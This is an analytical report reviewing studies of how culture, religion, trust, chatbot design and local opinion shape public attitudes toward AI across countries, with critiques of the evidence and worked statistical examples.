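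However, optimism about science does not explain why some countries are more favourable to AI than others. Of the study's three groups of countries, the one made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco is the least optimistic about science. Yet even after counting people who have not heard of AI, these countries are far more favourable to it than would be expected from their views of science.

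Optimism about science also predicts individuals' views of AI less well in these four countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in this optimism raises the probability of a favourable view of AI by about 14 percentage points in the mostly richer group and by 8 points in the group that includes Nigeria and Peru. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the study found no clear link. Flanders and Nungsari also trained a model on the other 23 countries and tested it in each of these four. Given one person with a favourable view and one without, it picked the right one less than 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.

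## Culture and religion as explanations

People in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco are more favourable to AI than one would expect from their views of science. These countries are also strongly religious, so religion is an obvious explanation to consider. But most research linking religion to attitudes towards machines began with Japan, a very different country.

### Spirits in objects

The writer Gal, quoted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, traces Japan's friendliness towards robots to animism and related beliefs in Shinto and Buddhism. Animism is the belief that rocks, rivers, tools and other things can have a spirit or life of their own. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, divinity lives in all parts of nature, and some Buddhists hold that objects share the character of the Buddha.

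In a fuller version of the argument, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* that early societies in both Asia and Europe were animist. Shinto and Buddhism continued to emphasise the coexistence of people and spirits, while medieval Christians ranked everything from rocks up through plants, animals and humans to God. Later Western thinkers dropped much of the theology but still put humans at the centre. On this account, a Japanese person can treat a robot as one of many non-human beings, while a Westerner sees it as an outsider and, if it is clever, as a threat to both people's jobs and their belief that humans are special.

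Yam and colleagues also discuss explanations that have little to do with religion, such as friendly robots in Japanese comics and contact with real ones. They acknowledge that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

Early surveys gave the religious theory little support. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) found in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* that Japanese respondents were significantly more concerned than others about the effect of robots on society. For *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries. On a scale from 1 (least negative) to 5 (most negative), Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, at 1.49, compared with 1.75 for the Japanese, 2.10 for Germans and 2.17 for the Chinese. The Japanese were the most negative on questions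 about robots and emotions.

About half the respondents came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and these people liked robots more than the others did. They made up roughly 60 per cent of both the American and Japanese samples but only 38 per cent of the German one. The comparison between Japan and the United States is therefore fairer than the comparison of either with Germany. (Mexicans were the most negative about interacting with robots, but there were only 21 of them.)

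More recent results depend on how researchers measure attitudes. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, gave Japanese and Dutch participants a questionnaire and an implicit association test. In the test, people use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when "robot" shares a key with "bad" than with "good" probably associates robots with bad things. The Japanese participants were more positive on the questionnaire, but both groups showed a similar, moderate preference for humans on the test.

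The Japanese participants may have given the answers they thought normal in Japan, or the test may miss opinions that people sincerely hold. Psychologists dispute how well such tests predict behaviour. The samples are also a concern, because 210 of the 389 Japanese recruits provided incomplete data, compared with 60 of the 280 Dutch recruits.

People's behavior toward robots does not fit the theory especially well either. According to *Global AI Ethics* (2019), ethnographers have found that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to use robots to care for elderly relatives, and a robot preacher lost credibility even in a Buddhist temple.

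### Are the Japanese more animist?

If animism explains why the Japanese are warmer towards machines, they should be more animist than other people, and animism should make people warmer towards machines. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, tested both claims on 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States. Participants read 13 short descriptions of someone mistreating a robot, such as shooting at it with a pellet gun, and rated how acceptable each act was.

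The Japanese objected more, by 0.54 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference. But they were no more animist than the Americans, so a higher level of animism can't explain the gap. The two countries also scored about the same on anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things.

Within Japan, more animist people cared more about robots (a standardised coefficient of 0.19, meaning that one standard deviation more animism went with 0.19 standard deviations more concern). In the United States, the link was slightly negative (−0.06). Perhaps Japanese animists count robots among the things that can have a spirit, while American animists do not. If so, the two cultures differ in how people apply animist feelings rather than in how many people have them.

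Ikari and colleagues instead attribute much of the national difference to anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the most important beings in the world. Americans scored higher on it, and those with higher scores cared less about robots. The published figures allow a rough check. The countries differed by about 0.34 standard deviations in anthropocentrism, and its coefficient in the United States was −0.22, so it could account for

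0.34 × 0.22 = 0.07 standard deviations

of the 0.54 gap, or about a seventh. In Japan the link was close to zero. (The paper describes it as negative but prints a coefficient of +0.06.) Most of the gap remains unexplained.

This test has its own weaknesses. The researchers left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too close to Shinto, so they may have missed the kind of animism in which Japan differs most. Also, someone who thinks it is wrong to shoot at a robot may still refuse to be diagnosed by one.

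A comparison of students in Canada gives better evidence that upbringing matters in some way. Folk and colleagues found that East Asian students born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking with AI more than Canadian-born East Asian students, according to PsyPost. Both groups had similar ancestry and lived in the same country. Folk and colleagues propose anthropomorphism as a key factor, but this is hard to reconcile with Ikari and colleagues' finding that levels of anthropomorphism were equal in Japan and the United States.

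### Models of the self

A second cultural theory concerns how people see themselves. Cultural psychologists distinguish an independent model, in which a person is separate from her surroundings and acts on them, from an interdependent one, in which she is part of them and adjusts to them. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that people apply the same model to machines, so people with an independent model would want to control AI, while those with an interdependent model would want to feel connected to it and would mind less if it influenced them.

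In a pilot study, 373 people chose between pictures that each contained a person and an environment, with arrows sized to show which influenced the other more. Chinese participants preferred more influence from the environment than European American or African American participants did.

In the main study, a different group of participants each read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home or helps a team at work, and rated how important it was to control the system and to feel connected to it. They then made nine choices between a more passive AI and a more active one, for example between one without feelings and one with them.

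| | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Share of variation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, from 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection, from 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Choices in favour of the more active AI | 24% | 36% | 68% | 33% |

The last column gives eta squared, a measure of effect size. Group membership accounts for little of the variation in how much control people want, but a good deal of the variation in whether they want AI to be active. For example, 82 per cent of the Chinese participants preferred an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24 per cent of the European Americans. The difference over control is easy to exaggerate, since the Chinese average was also well above the middle of the scale.

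Chinese participants gave lower ratings for control and higher ones for connection, so a habit of choosing high numbers can't explain these results. Other differences between the samples might explain them. The Chinese participants were younger, mostly men, and higher up their country's income scale. A third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. Ge and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included everyone who had failed the checks.

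The pilot study measured how people saw themselves and the main study measured what they wanted from AI, but no participant answered both sets of questions. This is the larger gap in the evidence, because neither study can show that people with an interdependent model are the ones who want connection. African Americans also fit the theory only loosely. They did not differ significantly from European Americans in the pilot study, yet in the main study they cared more about connection and preferred a more active AI.

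### Scores for whole countries

Many studies use existing scores for national culture instead of measuring it themselves. The best known come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. He averaged the answers in each country, looked for groups of questions whose averages varied together across countries, and interpreted each group as a dimension of culture. One dimension, individualism, is the degree to which people put their own goals and independence ahead of the group's goals. Another, power distance, is the degree to which less powerful people accept unequal power. Researchers later added other dimensions, partly from other surveys.

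Hofstede calculated power distance from three questions about work:

power distance = 135 − 25 × F + M − C

F is the average answer to how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very often) to 5 (very seldom). M is the percentage who say their manager decides without consulting them, and C is the percentage who would prefer a manager who consults them first. Adding 135 only shifts the scores so that most countries fall between 0 and 100. If F is 3, M is 50 and C is 45, the country scores 135 − (25 × 3) + 50 − 45 = 65.

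An individual can't have a score of this kind, because it depends partly on the percentage of respondents who favour a consultative boss. Answers to the three questions also correlate across countries but not among people within a country. Hofstede himself warned against using the scores to describe individuals.

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from their countries' averages. For example, trust in AI is higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, but the 47-country survey found that poorer people trust AI less than richer people do. Likewise, even if collectivist countries were more welcoming to AI, a collectivist Korean might be less welcoming than her individualist neighbour.

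### What a null result from 20 countries can show

Dong and colleagues compared each country's average fear of AI in six occupations with eight measures of its culture and found no significant correlation for any measure in any occupation. The measures were religiosity, looseness (how far a society tolerates people who break its norms), relational mobility (how freely people can choose their friends and partners), and five of Hofstede's dimensions, including individualism and power distance.

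That makes 48 correlations. With the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce two or three "significant" results in 48 independent tests, so finding none gives no hint of a hidden pattern. (The tests were not fully independent, because a country that fears AI judges tends to fear AI doctors too.)

But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to be at least 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 between individualism and fear only about a quarter of the time, and one of 0.6 about four times in five. The results therefore count against a strong link between these measures and fear, especially one that holds for all six jobs, but they can't rule out a modest one.

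They also do not show that culture is irrelevant. The list leaves out uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede's dimension for discomfort with the unknown, which seems more relevant to fear of a new technology than most of the others. A national score could also matter for trust or use even if it does not matter for fear.

### Culture can change what other things do

Culture might also influence attitudes without raising or lowering the national average. Wang and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies), cited by Flanders and Nungsari, found that national cultural dimensions change how strongly several other factors predict people's attitudes towards adopting AI and their intentions to adopt it, an effect called moderation.

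Suppose that people's intention to use an AI system depends partly on how useful they think it is:

intention = 3 + (0.3 + 0.3 × culture) × usefulness

Here usefulness is measured relative to the average rating, and culture is 0 in Country A and 1 in Country B. A person who rates the system one point more useful than average has an intention of 3.3 in Country A and 3.6 in Country B. Usefulness matters twice as much in Country B, yet the average intention is 3 in both countries. A researcher who compared only the averages, as Dong and colleagues did with fear, would find no effect of culture.

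The two findings are therefore compatible. Ikari and colleagues found the same pattern for animism, which was equal on average in Japan and the United States but was linked differently to concern for robots in each country. The ratings in which Germans gave more weight than Chinese participants to the benefits of AI also follow this pattern.

Usefulness can seem to matter less in one country because the question about it measures it less well there. National culture scores also correlate with other factors, including income, so a finding that usefulness matters more in individualist countries could equally be an effect of wealth.

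### Beyond East Asia

The contrast between Shinto and Christianity is a poor explanation of attitudes to AI worldwide. Ikari and colleagues group Islam with Christianity and Judaism as religions that place humans above the rest of creation, and note that the Qur'an calls people God's vice-regents. If such beliefs made people wary of machines, Muslim-majority countries should be among the wariest. Yet trust in AI is high in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, at least in online panels. Flanders and Nungsari also compared three groups of countries and found that, among people with an opinion, the group made up of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco was the most favourable.

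Islam alone does not explain that enthusiasm either, because Pakistan and Malaysia, which also have Muslim majorities, are in the least favourable group. Religious people also differ in their views of AI. The least favourable of the study's value profiles consists of religious people with restrictive views on family morality, 49 per cent of whom are favourable. In three other profiles with strong religious elements, 60 to 61 per cent are favourable, close to the highest figure for any profile.

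Attitudes to AI in Latin America are hard to explain with theories based on national cultural dimensions. Most Latin American countries score as collectivist and high in power distance, much like China and South Korea. But in the 2019 World Risk Poll, Latin Americans were more than four times as likely as East Asians to expect mostly harm from AI. Collectivism and respect for hierarchy alone probably don't explain why East Asians were so hopeful.

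Yam and colleagues note that about a third of humanity lives in South and South-East Asia, yet researchers know little about how people there see new machines. They cite one study in which Indian engineers reacted to robots much as people in Singapore did. A study of one profession can't show whether Hindu or Muslim beliefs affect how Indians feel about an AI doctor.

Some African philosophers start from *ubuntu*, the idea that a person becomes a person through other people. Ge and colleagues' reasoning implies that people who think of themselves this way should want to feel connected to AI. But someone could just as well conclude from *ubuntu* that a machine can't replace a nurse, because care is something people owe one another. By contrast, Ge and colleagues mention that some scholars have used Indigenous traditions in North America and Hawaii to argue that people should "make kin" with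 AI.

These are arguments about what a tradition implies, and believers may not draw the same conclusions. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Ikari and colleagues surveyed anyone in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. To test these arguments there, researchers would need to ask the same people about their beliefs and particular uses of AI, as Ikari and colleagues did for concern about robots. They would also need to compare people of different religions within one country, such as Christians and Muslims in Nigeria, who share a government and a national economy.

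## How people behave with AI, and what changes in design do

In surveys, the Japanese are among the people least willing to trust AI. Yet in an experiment with real money at stake, 79 per cent of Japanese participants took a risk on an AI partner that could have left them with nothing, almost the same share as in the United States. Trust measured by behaviour can therefore differ from trust reported in surveys, though each experiment measures only one kind of trust.

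### Why stated trust may not predict reliance

People rely on AI when they follow its advice or leave a task to it, and their reasons may have little to do with trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students about the help they got from AI and from teaching staff. The students trusted the staff more but relied more on AI, because it was always available, let them stay anonymous and spared them the awkwardness of asking. More trustworthy staff would not have removed that awkwardness. Similarly, a patient with an embarrassing symptom might describe it to a screening system even if she trusts the nurse more.

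General trust also seems to predict reliance on AI less well than trust in a particular system at a particular moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict whether they relied on AI. Its first experiment instead compares each decision with the trust in the assistant that the user reported just after the previous decision. National surveys usually measure something closer to general trust.

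More reliance on AI isn't necessarily better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). People rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A nurse who approves every suggestion from a system that is right nine times out of ten will usually get good results, but will also approve every mistake.

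### Taking advice

Many experiments on reliance ask a person for an estimate, show her some advice and then ask for a final estimate. Researchers can calculate how far she moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse thinks a patient can safely wait 60 minutes. The screening system recommends 20, and she settles on 30. The weight of advice is

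(30 − 60) ÷ (20 − 60) = 0.75.

A weight of 0 means that the nurse ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. If the advice matches her first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The weight does not depend on whether the advice was good. If the patient could really have waited 50 minutes, her first estimate was off by 10 minutes and her final one by 20.

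*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises early experiments in which people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. They did so when judging a picture, forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

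The largest experiment to include several non-Western countries used a simpler measure, whether people changed their answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Japan, South Korea and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time.

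People were most likely to switch when the recommendation came from a human analyst with "extensive testing and training". But when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. A general aversion to algorithms would not produce this pattern. People seem to have been more forgiving of inexperience in an AI than in a person.

Reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge and experience of it increased. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent at its peak and 16 per cent at the top. They also report a link between general trust in AI and switching, but general sentiment towards AI was statistically significant at the usual threshold in only one of four models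 that accounted for people's background in AI.

These results describe the nine countries together, because the models adjust for differences between countries instead of explaining them. The results can't show whether people in China follow AI advice more readily than people in Sweden.

*From OECD to India* compares how people in different countries judge AI and human experts. Participants from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considered humans less capable than AI but more morally trustworthy and more responsible. Indian participants trusted humans more than AI but thought both equally responsible. Indians are among the most trusting of AI in international surveys, but they don't necessarily trust it more than they trust people.

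Even a clear preference for AI advice may not affect what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither kind of advice changed people's behaviour when money was at stake.

### Trusting a machine with money

Economists measure trust with a game in which one player risks money on another. In the version Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used, a person starts with 100 points worth real money and decides how many to send to an AI. The researchers triple the points sent. The AI then decides how many to give back, and the game ends.

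If she sends 60 points, the AI receives 180. If it returns 90, she finishes with 40 + 90 = 130 points, more than she started with. If it returns nothing, she has only 40. The number of points she sends is the measure of trust.

The game matches the definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, since the player can lose money. But her risk depends on how the AI will treat her, not on how competent it is. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points. Someone who took this literally should have sent nothing, because such an AI would keep everything it received. A person might send very little for this reason and still let an AI read her X-ray.

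Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used a version with fewer choices. The first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points. Or she can take a risk and let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for himself with nothing for her. If she cares only about her own average winnings, she should take the risk when she thinks the chance of a fair response is above 30 ÷ 70, or about 43 per cent.

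Other participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each does best by not cooperating when the other does.

The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played one game, once, with either a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players in the same role had.

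| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI | US, with a human | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player, who takes the risk | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Second player, who can share or keep the gain | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Only the first row measures trust, and the two countries hardly differ in it when the partner is an AI. Japan's very low scores for stated trust seem to conflict with this, but the game and the surveys probably measure different things. In the game, people risk a few points on a machine's cooperation, which is very different from relying on a machine for a diagnosis.

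The countries differ in the second row, which shows how the second player behaved. This player knows that the first has already taken the risk, so he faces none himself and only has to decide whether to take advantage. Most Americans exploited the AI, but few exploited a human. The difference was much smaller in Japan.

Karpus and colleagues found that Japanese second players cooperated with AI 10 percentage points less often than with humans. With roughly 70 people in each group, the true difference could be zero or considerably larger than 10 points, so the data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that the exploitation of machines seen in the West is "absent in Japan". This game provides much stronger evidence for a weaker claim, that the Japanese exploit AI less than Americans do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but was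 not significant among people who expected their partner to cooperate.

Guilt may explain the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. This fits other evidence that the Japanese object more to people mistreating robots. But the researchers had no prior hypothesis about guilt, and participants rated it after the game, so their guilt may have been more a reaction to the result than a reason for their choice.

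Karpus conjectures in LMU's *Philosophy*, a statement from his university in Munich, that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. His reasoning is that the taxis will be slow where drivers and cyclists push in front of them because no human will mind. The games don't show whether anyone would want to ride in one. The Japanese participants also played in mid-2021, before ChatGPT was released, and more than two-thirds were men.

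### Making a chatbot more humanlike

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's design changes how people treat it. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food. On average, people in the six emerging economies found it more humanlike than people in the four advanced ones did.

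People in countries more culturally distant from the United States tended to find the chatbot more humanlike, but the correlation (0.52) was not significant with only ten countries. China is missing because the researchers could not connect their survey to the model there.

When asked directly, 75 per cent of participants rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree. But when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), whether it understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). A rating scale can evidently produce opinions that people would not have volunteered. (These percentages are approximate, because a language model sorted the answers and even the human coders often disagreed.)

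The second study used these comments to design four versions of the chatbot for 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. One group got a plain, factual chatbot with a robot emoji. For a second group, the chatbot had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, a casual tone and replies of varying speed and length. For a third, it was warm and empathetic and asked questions to build a relationship. The fourth group got both sets of changes.

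On a five-point scale, the first change alone made the chatbot seem 0.20 points more humanlike, the second alone 0.18 points, and both together 0.39 points, about the sum of the two separate effects. The researchers describe this increase as reliable across countries, but for the version with both changes it was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

People also sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the plain one (Cohen's *d* = 0.25). If message counts roughly follow bell curves, a random user of the humanlike version would send more messages than a random user of the plain one about 57 per cent of the time. The effect is small, but it could matter to a company with a billion users.

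The humanlike version did not increase trust. The amounts people sent in the trust game were almost identical (*d* = 0.002), and the samples were large enough to rule out even an effect of 0.20. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people trust a system when they think it is competent and shares their goals, and the changes did not affect either belief. A conversation about recipes may also give people little reason to trust or distrust a chatbot. Humanlike design might matter more when someone asks for medical advice.

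Countries may differ in ways the average doesn't show. In Brazil, humanlike cues raised stated trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a name, a human emoji and a casual tone, but without the extra warmth, lowered both. The researchers suggest that it seemed inauthentic to people familiar with humanlike machines. Another possible explanation is that the casual tone seemed rude, since Japanese marks politeness in its grammar.

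These national results are weak evidence. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect moderate effects but not small ones. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain chatbot on six outcomes in six countries. Chance alone would make about five of these 108 comparisons significant. The trust results they single out are also based on what Brazilians and Japanese said, not on the points they sent.

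*CompanionSim* (2026), a later study, found less variation in the effects of design. People in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria did not differ significantly in how they reacted to companionship behaviour by chatbots, but their general ratings of chatbots differed substantially. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by Indians. Two countries can therefore start from different levels of trust and still respond to a design change in much the same way. The study did not include Brazil or Japan, so it cannot show whether they are exceptions.

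### A model's national origin

Users may care about where an AI comes from as well as how it talks. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot in April 2026. The researchers told some participants that it was DiscoveryAI, made by an American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, made by a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's view on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

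Before the debate, people who had the chatbot labeled "Chinese" reported less trust in its human-like qualities, such as benevolence and integrity, but just as much trust in its ability to do the job. After three rounds of argument, both groups had changed their minds substantially. The label made no detectable difference to how far their views moved, or to how often they conceded a point or argued back.

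Stated trust again failed to predict behaviour, which could be dangerous here because people who say they are suspicious of a foreign chatbot may still be open to its arguments. Liu and colleagues conclude that labelling a model's origin may offer weak protection against foreign influence.

All the participants were American, both companies were invented, and the debates covered only two topics. Chinese users might react differently to an American label, and Indians might react differently to a Chinese one. People might also be more wary of a real company they had read about in the news.

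### Which ethical principles users put first

Developers who want to adapt AI to a country need to know what its people want, but if a survey only asks whether privacy or fairness matters, nearly everyone can say that both do. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead asked 829 users in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems for medicine, bank loans or education. Each system had four features, drawn from 11 ethical principles, and each person made 11 choices.

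The researchers then estimated how much each principle added to a system's appeal. In their model, the probability of choosing system A over system B is

exp(appeal of A) ÷ [exp(appeal of A) + exp(appeal of B)].

Privacy was the most valued principle overall, with an estimate of 0.226. Solidarity was among the least valued, and the researchers set it to zero as the baseline. Even the strongest preference was modest. If two systems differ only in that A offers privacy and B offers solidarity, the model predicts that 56 per cent of people will choose A. The equivalent figures are about 60 per cent in Australia and 52 per cent in China.

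| Country | Principles with the highest estimates |
|---|---|
| United States | Privacy and trust (about equal), then fairness |
| Germany | Privacy, then fairness and avoiding harm |
| Australia | Privacy and avoiding harm, then transparency |
| China | Fairness and transparency |

Chinese users gave significantly less weight than the overall average to privacy, avoiding harm, fairness, trust and responsibility. They may care less about these principles, or they may have answered less consistently. If half of a sample clicked at random, every estimate for that country would shrink towards zero. The Chinese participants came from a different online panel and were ten years younger on average than the Americans. The ranking of principles within China is more reliable evidence than the size of the estimates, and it puts fairness and transparency ahead of privacy.

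Translation may have affected one result. The German heading for the principle of avoiding harm means "no harm", while the Chinese one means "no malice". The points under the heading mentioned safety in both languages, but a Chinese reader who relied on the heading could have thought the principle was about bad intentions.

Carroll and colleagues also grouped users by their choices. The largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility, meaning that developers accept liability when something goes wrong. Chinese users were more likely than others to be in this group. The researchers suggest that these people leave ethics to regulators. Some may instead have been bored and not paying attention, which would produce similar choices.

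People may not use what they choose on a screen. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people who say they value privacy often use services that put it at risk.

### What has been tested and what is only recommended

Researchers have tried only a few design choices in both Western and non-Western countries, and they have measured different things each time.

| Design choice | Where tested | Result |
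|---|---|---|
| Humanlike style and warmth (Schimmelpfennig and colleagues) | Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, United States | More messages, but no more money entrusted |
| Companionship behaviour (*CompanionSim*) | India, Nigeria, United Kingdom, United States | Similar reactions in all four |
| Describing an AI adviser as thoroughly tested (Horowitz and Kahn) | Nine countries, analysed together | Just under two points more switching |
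| Features based on ethical principles (Carroll and colleagues) | Australia, China, Germany, United States | Different stated choices, with no system to use |
| Label of national origin (Liu and colleagues) | United States only | Less stated trust in the "Chinese" model, equal persuasion |

Proposals to adapt AI to each culture go further than these results support. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call for culturally adaptive design, and Carroll and colleagues advise developers to favour the principles that local users value most. The match score suggests a third approach, giving an AI doctor or judge the traits that people in a country expect of someone in that job. None of these studies showed that a version built for a particular country worked better there than a standard one.

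In a simple test of localisation, researchers could develop two versions of a screening system, one styled for Japan and one for Brazil, and randomly assign patients in both countries to one or the other. If localisation works, each version should outperform the other in the country it was designed for. A version that did better in both countries would be the better design overall.

The test should also measure whether patients follow the system when it is right and question it when it is wrong, because a style they like could lead them to accept more bad advice. Getting people to rely on AI appropriately is difficult even without comparing cultures. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to do this helped in seven cases, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results may not apply to experienced nurses.

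## What the differences justify in deployment and governance

Evidence that the public accepts an AI system is not enough to justify deploying it, because a company can make people like a system without making it more accurate. Public acceptance differs from acceptability, which is a judgement about what ought to be allowed. People may reject an acceptable system or accept an unacceptable one. Patients, for example, may welcome a screening system that often misses heart attacks in women, because nobody has told them about the mistakes.

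People may reject a system that would help them. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 60 per cent of American adults were uncomfortable with AI being part of tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. Even if a diagnostic system caught more cancers than doctors did, this discomfort would be a reason not to force the system on anyone.

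### Why defer to local opinion

The main argument for deferring to local opinion is that the people who will live with a system should decide whether to have it. They also know things that outsiders don't, such as how long patients wait and whether the clinic's staff take bribes. The answers to some questions also depend on people's values. Software engineers can measure how much faster a clinic would work if it shared patients' records, but they can't measure how much privacy that speed is worth.

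A second argument is that rich countries have often set standards for everyone else, and these can suit poorer countries badly. A rule that a nurse must check every AI rating is easy to follow in a well-staffed hospital. In a district with no nurses, the same rule may leave patients unscreened.

These are good arguments for letting people decide, but a survey is a poor way to do it, because respondents usually answer within seconds, without hearing the case for or against a system. Deferring to local opinion can also mean accepting foreign standards. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found that 46 per cent of Nigerians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 79 per cent trusted the United States, 79 per cent China and 72 per cent the European Union.

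### When acceptance is weak evidence

People may accept AI because they have little political influence. Acceptance tends to be higher in less democratic countries, and someone who has never been able to refuse a government system may see no point in objecting to one that uses AI. But dismissing people's views because they live under an authoritarian government would give them even less influence. It is better to find out whether they still use the system when they can refuse it privately and without penalty.

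Poor alternatives can have a similar effect. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that people adjust to what they can get, as the fox in the fable does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A patient who has never been able to see a doctor may be quite content with an AI one. She is not irrational, and banning the system would leave her worse off. Her acceptance is a good reason to let her use it, but it neither shows that she would prefer it to a doctor nor excuses her government from training more doctors.

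People may also know too little about AI. Of the Indians in Pew's survey, 35 per cent had heard nothing about it, yet 89 per cent trusted their country to regulate it. At least

89 + 35 − 100 = 24 per cent

must therefore have trusted their country to regulate a technology they had never heard of. Voters everywhere decide on matters they know little about, so ignorance doesn't cancel anyone's right to a say. It is a reason to explain the system, including its mistakes, and ask again.

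The hardest problem is that the national majority who accept a system may not be the people it harms. Suppose police install facial recognition in a city of a million people, and the system wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 members of the majority but 1 in 1,000 members of a minority that makes up a tenth of the city. It would wrongly flag 90 people from the majority and 100 from the minority. If everyone in the majority approved and everyone in the minority objected, a poll would show 90 per cent acceptance, even though more than half of the people wrongly flagged belonged to the minority. Although defenders of majority rule can reply that nearly every policy has losers, democracies limit what a majority may do to a minority, and a survey of acceptance doesn't account for those limits.

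All four objections apply in rich countries too. They don't justify outsiders in overruling people in Nigeria or India over every disagreement, but they do suggest treating acceptance and refusal differently. If well-informed people refuse to let AI replace a nurse, they usually keep the nurse, whereas if they accept, they expose themselves and others to a new risk. Informed refusal by the people affected should therefore usually be enough to stop a replacement, while acceptance should remove only one objection to it. This difference is smaller where there is no nurse, because refusing the system then also harms people.

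### Calibrated trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review of research on how people rely on machines, set the goal of calibration, meaning that people's trust matches what the system can do. Governments and companies, by contrast, often treat low trust in AI as a problem to solve.

Suppose nurses in two countries rate patients' urgency correctly 85 per cent of the time. A screening system is right 95 per cent of the time in the first country and 80 per cent in the second, where it works less well in the local language. If a publicity campaign makes all the nurses trust the system enough to follow it without question, patients benefit in the first country, where accuracy rises by 10 points, but are harmed in the second, where it falls by 5.

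AI performs unevenly across languages. *IrokoBench* (Adelani and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in 17 African languages on mathematics, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. The models did much worse in these languages than in English or French. Newer models are better, so the size of the gap in that study is out of date. But a clinic can't assume the gap has closed for its own patients, who may mix two languages or use a local expression for chest pain that appears in no test.

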